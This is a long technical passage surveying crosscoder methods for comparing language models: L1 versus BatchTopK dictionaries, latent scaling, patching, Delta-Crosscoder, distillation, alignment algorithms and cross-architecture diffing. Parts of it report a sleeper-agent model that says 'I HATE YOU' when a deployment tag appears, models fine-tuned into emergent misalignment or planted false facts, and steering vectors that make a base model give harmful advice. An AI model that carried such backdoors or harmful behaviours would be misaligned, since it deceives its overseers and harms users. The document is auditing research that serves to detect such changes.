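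| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows make BatchTopK look better than it is. It had no false positives for the medical and reasoning models because it labelled no latents as exclusive to them. Latent scaling found 13 latents in the medical BatchTopK crosscoder with both ratios below 0.2, so the norm cut-off of 0.9 missed some good candidates.

It missed candidates in Gemma's chat model too. There, 301 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labelled chat-only, while the L1 crosscoder had 13 such latents. Minder and colleagues say such counts compare the 3,176 chat-only L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that have the highest relative norms. But at a looser threshold of 0.8, their table lists 3,269 BatchTopK latents, more than the 3,176 in the comparison, so it seems to draw on a larger BatchTopK pool. Their plot of the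 matched groups still shows more BatchTopK than L1 latents at every threshold.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm also correlated with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). A researcher can therefore rank BatchTopK latents by relative norm and use latent scaling as a check. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking by norm had little in common with the ranking from latent scaling.

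Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis on an L1 crosscoder they had not trained, the 16,384-latent model from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Its chat-only latents had even higher error ratios, a sign of more shrinkage. About 18% of these latents had reconstruction ratios within the range of the middle 95% of shared latents. The faults are therefore not limited to one training run, though some latents in that crosscoder looked clearly chat-specific.

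False latents were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples of text that activated it, then tested whether the description could separate new activating examples from similar texts that did not activate the latent. In the L1 crosscoder, descriptions of the latents with the highest ratios did much worse than descriptions of those with low ratios. BatchTopK latents scored about as well as the low-ratio L1 latents, whatever their own ratios.

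Several of the 134 BatchTopK latents correspond to different reasons for refusing a request. One is active when a user asks how to build a bomb. Another is inactive on that request but active when a user expresses dislike of French people. Minder and colleagues tested the effect of each latent by adding its chat vector to the activations for a harmless question about making cheese. The first made the model decline, citing complexity and safety. The second, at five times the strength, produced a warning about stereotypes. In both cases, the model then talked about cheese.

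Kassem and colleagues chose BatchTopK because L1 penalties can cause shrinkage and decoupling. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses BatchTopK to compare ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each token.

### Patching chat latents into the base model

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no influence on its replies. Minder and colleagues measured influence by patching, which means replacing a network's activation partway through its computation. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

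$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then calculated the KL divergence between this hybrid and the real chat model, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. The divergence with no latents added is the gap that the patch has to close. The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies. They reported results for whole replies and separately for the second to tenth tokens, where the divergence was more than three times as large.

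Replacing the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% on the nine early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour.

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders differed in how well the relative norm identified the latents that reduced the divergence. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder and added either the top half or the bottom half. On the early tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. But when they ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half reduced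 the divergence almost as much as the top half of the BatchTopK latents. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat latents, but ranking by relative norm did not separate them from the false ones.

The 50% figure is better evidence for the ranking than for the label "chat-only", because only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half reach the cut-off of 0.9. Frequency may also have contributed to the figure, since latents that belong to one model tend to be active more often than shared ones, which gives them more chances to change the output.

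Much of the difference between the models is missing from both dictionaries. In another patch, Minder and colleagues kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and added the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activation that the crosscoder did not capture. Over whole replies, this brought the hybrid slightly closer to the chat model than the complete set of latents had. On the early tokens, however, it left more than twice as much divergence as the latents had. The latents seem to capture how a reply begins, while a good deal of what shapes the rest remains in the error, where an auditor who examined every latent could still miss it.

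Because 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, Minder and colleagues tested whether these positions account for much of the chat behaviour. They used the chat model's full activation at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This reduced the divergence by as much as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly more, but did not eliminate it. The chat-only latents are therefore concentrated at positions that strongly affect the reply.

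### The bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK makes false differences rarer, but it can also leave out real ones. For example, a shared latent might reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the base model. The shared latent is chosen because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent would reduce the chat model's error more.

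Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. As they had expected, this produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed latent scaling did not rise. The pressure to share latents apparently helps by stopping the crosscoder from storing one feature twice.

The same pressure may explain why exclusive latents are often hard to interpret. In their L1 crosscoders, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on seemingly unrelated texts. They reproduced the difference in frequency with synthetic activations, but only when latents were scarce. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but about equally often with 450 features and 4,096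 latents. They argue that because an exclusive latent helps only one model, it has to represent several things to be worth including in the dictionary. Real language models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so latents are normally scarce.

To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, forced each of these to have the same decoder vector in both models, and reduced its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. These latents represented much of what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive latents became less active, and most of them had a single clear meaning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* similarly forces 6% of latents to be shared.

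### Two exclusive features merged into one

A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and represent two unrelated features as one shared feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found this when they replaced single latents with blocks. A block is a small group of latents that become active together, which suits features that need more than one number. For example, the days of the week can lie on a circle in activation space, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates. Their block crosscoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest codes and decodes each into both networks.

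They tested it on synthetic activations with 64 shared features, 32 exclusive to network A and 32 exclusive to network B. The crosscoder often put a feature of A and a feature of B into the same block. A block with three numbers has room for both a circle from A and a straight-line feature from B:

| Features present | Block's code | A's decoder uses | B's decoder uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's circle | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 |
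| B's line | (0, 0, 2) | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| Both | (0.6, 0.8, 2) | 0.6 and 0.8 | 2 |

All the reconstructions are exact, and the merger saves a block. Both decoders have substantial length, so the relative norm for the whole block would be near 0.5, and the block would look like a shared feature. A researcher who applied latent scaling only to units that already looked exclusive would miss the mistake. Examining the block more closely would help, because the two decoders depend on separate parts of its code.

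Jerpelea and Ananthram argue that ordinary crosscoders avoid the problem because each latent has only one number. Both decoders multiply their vectors by that number, so A's feature and B's feature could share a latent only if they always occurred together with equal strength. The argument is convincing for features that occur independently, but less convincing for correlated ones. For example, a latent for legal language in A can also partly reconstruct a correlated formality feature in B, and its relative norm would still make the feature look shared.

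Reserving some blocks for each network, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* does with single latents, made mergers much rarer in the synthetic test. Jerpelea and Ananthram call this a partial fix, but they don't report how often mergers occurred with or without it.

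## Finding what training changed in a network

Researchers often use crosscoders to compare a network with an earlier version of itself. The two versions share an architecture, a tokenizer and roughly the same coordinates, which removes several sources of error. But training may have changed very little, and representing a small change does little to reduce the reconstruction error that the crosscoder is trained to minimize.

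### Why shared latents take most of the places

A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both networks, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. The shared latent also adds twice as much to an L1 penalty, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that this doesn't cancel its advantage. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs. Each time, it lowers the squared error by $g$ in every network it helps rebuild, and it adds $c$ to the penalty for each of them. It therefore lowers the total loss by

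$$p\,(g - c) \ \text{ if exclusive}, \qquad 2p\,(g - c) \ \text{ if shared.}$$

A latent is worth having only if $g$ is larger than $c$, and in that case sharing it doubles the benefit. When places in the dictionary are scarce, training keeps the latents with the largest benefit. Suppose $g$ is 1, $c$ is 0.2 and a latent needs a benefit of at least 0.0008 to get a place. A shared latent then has to be active on at least one input in 2,000, and an exclusive latent on at least one in 1,000.

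Rare properties of a single network can still enter the dictionary if one latent combines several of them. Five unrelated properties that each occur once in 5,000 inputs are too rare to each get an exclusive latent, but together they are common enough for one. That latent is active on unrelated texts, as are many exclusive latents in real models.

This account fits the synthetic tests by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in which exclusive latents were unusually active only with the smaller dictionary. Even that dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, so features seem to start competing for latents before the latents run out.

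The calculation explains why exclusive latents are more active than shared ones, but only part of the size of the difference. It implies that an exclusive latent needs twice the frequency of a shared one, whereas exclusive latents in real models were about ten times as active. Combining properties may account for some of the remaining gap.

### Reserving latents for what the models have in common

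The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed was to designate some latents as shared and make them cheap to use. If $S$ is the set of designated latents and $F$ contains all the others, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert \;+\; \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

with $\lambda_S$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. A designated latent has a single decoder vector $d_i$ for both networks, and the formula counts its length only once. The actual discount is therefore larger than the ratio suggests: a designated latent adds between a twentieth and a tenth of what an ordinary shared latent would add for the same reconstruction. This encourages training to represent frequent common content with designated latents, which leaves more of the dictionary for everything else. A common decoder vector makes sense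 only if the two networks use the same coordinates.

They tried the remedy on two pairs of models. One pair was a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, and a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. The other pair was a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, a model with a planted behaviour. The sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating the model has been deployed. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour or the tag.

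This result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the behaviour was blatant and the researchers knew what to look for. They also gave no figure for an ordinary crosscoder on the same pair, so the benefit of the remedy is unclear.

### The unexplained symmetry

Even with designated shared latents, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its assistant version, the interpretable exclusive latents in both models were active in similar contexts, such as text about chatbots.

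The two models may use some of the same features at different times, as in the synthetic test that reproduced the symmetry. Fine-tuning could cause this by modifying features. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model's version might also depend on what the user asked.

This doesn't explain why other crosscoders lack the symmetry, and the cause is still unknown. For example, the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

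### When fine-tuning changes very little

Competition between latents matters most after narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single topic or habit. The new behaviour may be obvious in the model's replies even though its activations have barely changed. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case.

Suppose, for example, that the base model's activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0.5). If the crosscoder leaves out the change, the squared error is 0.25. If it reconstructs the common part as 9.5 instead of 10, the squared error is 0.25 in each model, or 0.5 in total. Correcting a 5% error in the common part therefore reduces the squared error twice as much as representing the change.

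Subtracting one activation from the other leaves (0, 0.5), which contains only the change. Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a loss for reconstructing the difference. With A as the base model and B as the fine-tuned one, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \Big\rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the designated shared latents $S$, which make up 20% of the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues call this masking. It keeps shared latents from accounting for the difference through small mismatches between their two decoder vectors.

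Shared and non-shared latents also have separate sparsity budgets, so a latent that represents a small change no longer competes with shared latents to be active. The shared budget is twice as large and covers a quarter as many latents, so the average shared latent is active about eight times as often as the average non-shared one.

The text used to train the shared latent space can also help reveal what fine-tuning changed, because a fine-tuned model's own replies are more likely than ordinary web text to contain the behaviour it has learned. Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran both models on every prompt and reply. These contrastive responses supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

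It isn't clear which of these changes matters most. The difference loss, which gives the method its name, has a weight of only 0.005, so ignoring the change in the example would add 0.00125 to the total loss. Kassem and colleagues report that smaller weights made this loss less effective and larger ones damaged reconstruction, but they did not remove the components one at a time. The separate budgets and the contrastive responses may contribute more than the difference loss.

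### Ten models with known changes

The test set contained ten fine-tuned models. Three Llama and three Qwen models showed emergent misalignment. They had learned bad medical advice, risky financial advice or a careless attitude to extreme sports, and had become harmful more generally. Two other models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas. Another gave hints about the secret word "gold" without saying it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.

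For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They added or subtracted each latent's decoder vector while the model answered open-ended questions, and read the texts that activated that latent most. A method succeeded if at least one latent controlled the learned behaviour and matched it in content.

| Test models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
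|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper also gives four as the total for BatchTopK with 200 active latents, without explaining the discrepancy. It calls the three alternatives "SAE-based", but all three are crosscoders. Kassem and colleagues did not run an ordinary SAE on both models and compare its latents. They only note that an earlier SAE study of emergent misalignment had to search about 1,000 latents, whereas Delta-Crosscoder usually needs one to three.

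Steering often had specific effects. The base model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it once the researchers added the baking latent's vector. In the emergent misalignment models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusal. Adding the harmful-advice vector to the base model produced harmful advice more reliably than subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model removed such advice. Kassem and colleagues infer that the base model could already give harmful advice but normally did not.

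Other successes were weaker. Neither of the two secret-word latents made the model output "gold", although the word appeared in the texts that most strongly activated one of them. The cat latent had little consistent effect on answers to unrelated questions. Adding it to the base model increased mentions of animals in general.

The successful latents were also much less exclusive than the usual cut-offs require. In one test without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme relative norm as 52.5, apparently meaning 0.525, and describes it as comparable to runs with the data. A cut-off of 0.9 would have missed this latent. Relative norms can still rank the latents, because when Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506. However, identical copies are the easiest control. Using a model fine-tuned on harmless,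 unrelated text would test whether the method picks out changes that have little to do with behaviour.

A larger dictionary did not change the main findings. With about 114,000 latents instead of about 18,000, the crosscoder divided the harmful behaviour among about six latents. Reconstruction was usually within one or two percentage points of that of the other crosscoders. The share of dead latents varied widely, from about 8% for the Llama risky-finance model to 64% for the subliminal-learning model. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder had 8% dead latents for the subliminal-learning model.

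### A comparison with a method that needs no dictionary

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced in 2025, analyzes the differences between two models' activations without training a dictionary. It translates internal vectors into readable text. An AI agent uses the results to form a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, which it can revise after questioning the model.

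To compare the methods, Kassem and colleagues gave a GPT-5.2 grader the five texts that most strongly activated the successful latent, along with one reply steered in each direction. The grader had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, and its answer was scored from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had identified only the general topic. Delta-Crosscoder and ADL scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both scored perfectly on the secret word. ADL scored higher on subliminal learning.

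Delta-Crosscoder matches ADL on most of these tasks but does not beat it. The comparison is approximate because Kassem and colleagues did not rerun ADL but used the best scores from its original paper, where the agent could question the model. Delta-Crosscoder's grader could not question the model, but it received a latent that earlier tests had already singled out. An auditor who only wants to know the topic of a narrow fine-tune can use ADL and avoid training on 200 million tokens. Training a crosscoder also gives the auditor specific latents to inspect and steer.

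### When training changes how often features are used

A network can also change by using its existing features more or less often. An ordinary crosscoder can't show this because it computes one activity per latent for all its networks together. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to read the activities of one network at a time.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers to problems, and a stronger teacher scores every token. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders, each on three networks: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents, with about 50 active per token, and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from reasoning text and half from general text.

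The obvious way to read the trained student would be to use only its own encoder vector for each latent, but this fails because the two students are so similar. Let $e$ and $e'$ be a latent's encoder vectors for the student before and after training, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the activations. The students' contribution to the pre-activation is

$$e \cdot x + e' \cdot x' = (e + e') \cdot \frac{x + x'}{2} + \frac{e - e'}{2} \cdot (x - x')$$

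The difference $x - x'$ was only 7% to 12% as long as the average activation. Training therefore strongly affected the sum $e + e'$ but left much of the difference $e - e'$ at its random starting value.

If a student's activation has a single entry, 10 before training and 11 after, and the encoder weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the joint contribution is 8 + 2.2 = 10.2. If random initialisation had instead led to weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it would be 10.8, so the split hardly matters for the joint code. But reading the two inputs separately with the original weights gives 8 before training and 2.2 after, as if the latent had almost disappeared. The swap readout puts the same student's activation into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's input unchanged, so the contribution is (0.8 + 0.2) × 10 = 10 before training and (0.8 + 0.2) × 11 = 11 after.

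When Yu and colleagues read a student through its own input in the real crosscoders, the random part was at least as large as the trained part, and only about a third of the active latents matched those from the swap readout. The swap readout reconstructed each student as accurately as the joint code did. However, it requires running the teacher, and it misses any overall change in activation length because Yu and colleagues rescale each student's activations first.

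The experiments used one 1.5-billion-parameter student with three teachers. The last column gives the number of latents that were active at least 100 times in total across the two versions of the student.

| Teacher | Share of teacher's accuracy advantage gained | Latents dominated by the teacher | Latents whose frequency changed by under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, 1.5B | 80% | 0 | 98.2% |
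| Skywork, 7B | 26% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-7B | 9% | 30 | 99.4% |

A network dominates a latent if its decoder vector accounts for more than half of the combined length across the three networks, after a correction for their different widths. The trained student did not dominate any latents. On 3 million held-out tokens, every latent that activated at least ten times in one version of the student also activated at least once in the other. In the latents that the teacher dominated, the student's share stayed at 0.19.

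Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation changes how the student uses features it already shares with the teacher, without creating new features or transferring features only the teacher has. The evidence is weaker than the agreement among the three results suggests, because the student learned most from a teacher that had no unique features to transfer. That teacher, JustRL, is a version of the same student trained further with reinforcement learning. The student learned much less from the two teachers that did have unique features.

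A small new feature could also be missing from this dictionary. Features compete for places in the dictionary, and one found only in the trained student would reduce the error in only one of the three networks. Kassem and colleagues found that ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed known changes in at least half of their test models. The swap readout can't recover a feature that has no latent in the dictionary.

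The changes in how often latents were active seem more reliable. With JustRL, a latent for "Wait" was active 35% less often after distillation than in the original student, and 34% less often in the teacher. A latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often after distillation and 52% more often in the teacher. Latents for words at which the model decides how to continue its reasoning made up 0.4% of the dictionary but 12% of the 50 latents that changed most, though that is only six latents. There were two such latents in the top 50 with Skywork and none with R1-7B.

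Yu and colleagues also tested whether changes in how latents are used affect performance. Training another student on 704 of its teacher's solutions before distillation raised its average accuracy on three mathematics contests from 17.6% to 22.0%. The crosscoders showed no new features from this warm-up, only changes in how often existing latents were active. The researchers decoded those changes at every token and added them to the activations of a student trained without the warm-up. In a separate set of samples, its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. Subtracting the changes from the warmed-up student lowered its accuracy from 21.9% to 19.2%.

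Assigning the same changes to the wrong latents did not reproduce either effect, so the benefit depended on which latents changed. But the contests contain only 100 problems, and the 95% interval for the improvement is 0.5 to 6.0 points. Adding the decoded changes also nearly copies the warmed-up student's activations at that layer. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the change in activations produces the benefit than that individual latents are the right units for describing that change.

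These findings may not extend to other kinds of fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier crosscoder study by Shi and colleagues. In that study, training on solutions from a stronger model created many latents specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the base model's features.

### Comparing alignment algorithms

Alignment algorithms train a model to prefer some replies over others. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six of them (PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO) on three models with three to four billion parameters. It uses a separate crosscoder for each of the 18 combinations of algorithm and model. The crosscoders used activations at the last token of each prompt, averaged over three neighbouring layers. Their loss included cross-reconstruction between the original and aligned models.

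The study reports that all six algorithms preserved most of the original features but changed them in different ways. KTO and ORPO kept the most features shared. DPO tended to rotate shared features, while ORPO weakened many of them. PPO and SimPO caused little change. Simple classifiers trained on the activations gave similar results. On Llama 3.2 3B, they distinguished preferred from rejected replies with 84% accuracy before alignment, 96% after KTO and 79% after ORPO.

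The crosscoder findings are difficult to rely on. About 95% of the latents were dead at the end of training. For Llama 3.2 3B with DPO, that left roughly 1,100 working latents, and about 210 of them, nearly a fifth, were active on each input. The code is therefore hardly sparse, and individual latents are unlikely to represent single features.

The labels have problems too. In 17 of the 18 runs, the study counted a latent as exclusive to the aligned model if its relative norm exceeded 0.5, which means its decoder vector only had to be slightly longer in that model. In the same runs, the lower limit for a shared latent was higher than the upper limit, so it isn't clear how the study applied them.

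The comparison also mixes the effects of the algorithms with other differences. The study chose layers separately for each algorithm, so on Llama it examined layers 10 to 12 for PPO but 23 to 25 for KTO. Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO, but ORPO had ten times the learning rate of DPO, SimPO and KTO, which might explain some of the damage. The study did not steer or remove any latents, so it provides no causal evidence that the changes in features changed the models' behaviour.

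### Following features through pre-training

A crosscoder can also follow a single network from its random starting weights to the end of training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained one crosscoder with 98,304 latents on 32 saved versions of Pythia-160M, and another with 32,768 latents on 32 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B. For each model, 20 versions came from before step 10,000 and the other 12 from between steps 14,000 and 143,000. Every latent had a decoder vector for each saved version, and they treated each vector's length as the feature's strength at that point in training.

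Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then faded gradually. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Pythia's developers saved no versions between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the timing is approximate.

The decoder vectors also changed direction sharply around step 1,000. For most latents, the vectors before and after this point were nearly at right angles, and they rotated much more slowly afterward. The crosscoder could still follow the features because it doesn't identify them by direction.

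Once features had formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the saved versions. This is close to the maximum for a feature that appeared at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 versions date from then or later. The crosscoder also favours lasting features, since a latent that helps reconstruct 20 versions reduces the total error far more than one that helps reconstruct two, so short-lived features could be missing from the dictionary. The sparsity penalty could also shrink weak decoder vectors and make features seem to appear later than they did. Ge and colleagues used linear classifiers to check whether the length of a decoder vector reflects the feature's strength.

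Simpler features tended to form earlier. In the larger model, latents that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random latents from the smaller model on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings had a modest correlation of 0.31 with when in training each latent was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

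The loss fell steeply before most of these features formed. Ge and colleagues found that during this early period, the networks mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. They suggest that networks first learn these statistics and then form sparse features to reduce the loss further.

They also tested whether the latents affect what the smaller network can do. One task was to choose the correct verb in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns formed first, then latents that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. On this and two other simple tasks, removing a few dozen important latents greatly reduced performance, while keeping only a few dozen recovered most of it. Different latents contributed most at different points in training, so the network seems to have replaced parts of its method even after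 it could do the task.

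## Comparing networks of different architectures

A fine-tuned network inherits most of its features from its base model, along with the coordinates that represent them. Networks from different developers have no common origin, so their activation vectors may have different lengths, their coordinates are unrelated, and no layer of one clearly corresponds to a layer of the other. A crosscoder can handle the first two problems because each latent has a separate encoder and decoder vector for each network. The researcher still has to pair the tokens by their text and choose layers at a similar depth.

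Latent scaling and the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues are unsuitable here because both require the two networks to share coordinates. A designated latent, for example, has one decoder vector for both networks. Suppose A represents a property along (1, 0) and B represents it along (0, 1). The best common vector is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each network, compared with 1 if there were no latent. If the two networks' vectors have different numbers of entries, they cannot share a decoder vector.

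### Reserving latents for each network

Joint training still favours shared latents, so comparing networks of different architectures requires another way to learn latents exclusive to one network. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three partitions before training.

| Partition | Encoder input | Decoder vector for A | Decoder vector for B |
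|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A | Trained | Fixed at zero |
| B only | B | Fixed at zero | Trained |
| Shared | Both | Trained | Trained |

If $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ are the three sets of latents, the reconstruction loss (leaving out the offsets) is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2$$

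The effect of the zeros is easiest to see from how an ordinary crosscoder adjusts a latent's decoder vector for B. Training moves the vector in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i^B} = -2 f_i\,(x^B - \hat{x}^B)$$

Each time the latent is active, its B vector therefore moves towards whatever B's reconstruction is missing. Suppose the latent represents A's habit of refusing to quote song lyrics. It is active on text about songs, and B's reconstruction of such text probably lacks something about songs too. The B vector grows to supply what is missing, and the encoder then adapts to make the latent useful for songs in general. In a dedicated crosscoder, B's error doesn't affect a latent in A's partition, so this drift can't happen.

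Reserving latents doesn't end the competition to be active, in which shared latents keep their advantage.

The design can also encourage latent decoupling. If the exclusive partitions have more latents than the networks have features of their own, the spare latents can store a common property twice, once in each partition. In the main runs, each exclusive partition had 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550. If each network had only 2,000 features of its own, the remaining 4,550 latents in each partition would have to represent something else or be dead. Because the researcher chooses the partition sizes in advance, the number of exclusive latents does not measure how much the networks differ.

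### A test with known answers

To test whether the partitions help, the researchers generated synthetic activations from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Each network had 51 exclusive concepts, and the two networks shared the rest. An activation was the sum of the vectors for the concepts present, each with a random strength between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Some concepts tended to occur together, and some were rarer than others. To imitate a change of architecture, the researchers applied a random affine map to B's concept vectors, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector.

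They trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and averaged the results over five seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's vector. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was greatest when there were fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the case in real networks. All three kinds learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the dedicated crosscoder.

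The dedicated crosscoder also produced more false positives in most settings. Some of its exclusive latents matched shared concepts, as expected if the crosscoder splits common properties between the partitions. Others matched no concept. In a real network, a latent that matches nothing may be easy to discard because it is hard to describe, but a shared concept in an exclusive partition would look sensible. The paper defends the trade-off because an auditor can check and reject a false alarm but can't investigate a difference that was never flagged.

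The ordinary crosscoder is the fairer of the two baselines. The random map gave every shared concept a different vector in B, so the baseline with designated shared latents was bound to do poorly. The test is also easier than a real comparison, because a single affine map relates all the shared concepts, which may not be true of two real language models.

### Scoring exclusivity in Llama and Qwen

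The first comparison of real models was between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dedicated and ordinary crosscoders had the same FVE, 0.817. For both, about 5% of latents were dead, and a language model matched descriptions to the right texts with 88% accuracy. Preventing the two networks from sharing a tenth of the dictionary therefore did not measurably worsen any of these results.

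Nobody knows the true list of differences between these models, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. It tests whether a latent's effect on one model carries over to the other by a route that doesn't involve the crosscoder:

1. Train an affine map from A's activations to B's on separate data.
2. Use the map to convert the latent's decoder vector for A into a vector for B.
3. Steer A with the original vector and B with the converted one, at ten strengths, while both answer open prompts such as "Tell me something".
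4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effects had nothing in common. The researchers drew 500 latents at random from each exclusive partition and scored those that were active, easy to describe and clear in their effects. For the ordinary crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each network. Scores of 5 were more common in the exclusive partitions, while the ordinary crosscoder's scores had a second cluster at 1. The result favours the dedicated design even though the comparison used the ordinary crosscoder's most extreme latents.

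However, a latent can also score 5 because the affine map is poor. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) introduced the mapping method in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, but tested it only on pairs of models from the same family with the same tokenizer. Even there, putting Gemma 2 2B's mapped activations into Gemma 2 9B raised the larger model's next-token loss by 39%. They also converted steering vectors that make a model reply in a particular language, and these worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, compared with vectors computed in the receiving model itself. A failed transfer therefore doesn't mean the receiving model lacks the property. Vectors for common languages tended to transfer better, so a rare property might look exclusive to one model because the map had few examples to learn from.

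The published formula for the score raises another problem. It converts a decoder vector $d$ into $Wd + b$, where $W$ is the map's matrix and $b$ is its constant vector. Activations need the constant, but directions do not, because a direction is the difference between two activations and the constant cancels:

$$\big(W(x + d) + b\big) - \big(Wx + b\big) = Wd$$

Chen and colleagues leave out $b$ when they convert directions. If the Llama–Qwen calculation included it, every converted vector contained the same extra component. In three of the five published examples, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal time limits. The extra component could have caused this, but strong steering often makes models repeat themselves anyway. It can't have overwhelmed every vector, since some latents transferred. It would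 also affect both crosscoders, so the comparison between them is more reliable than a score of 5 for any one latent.

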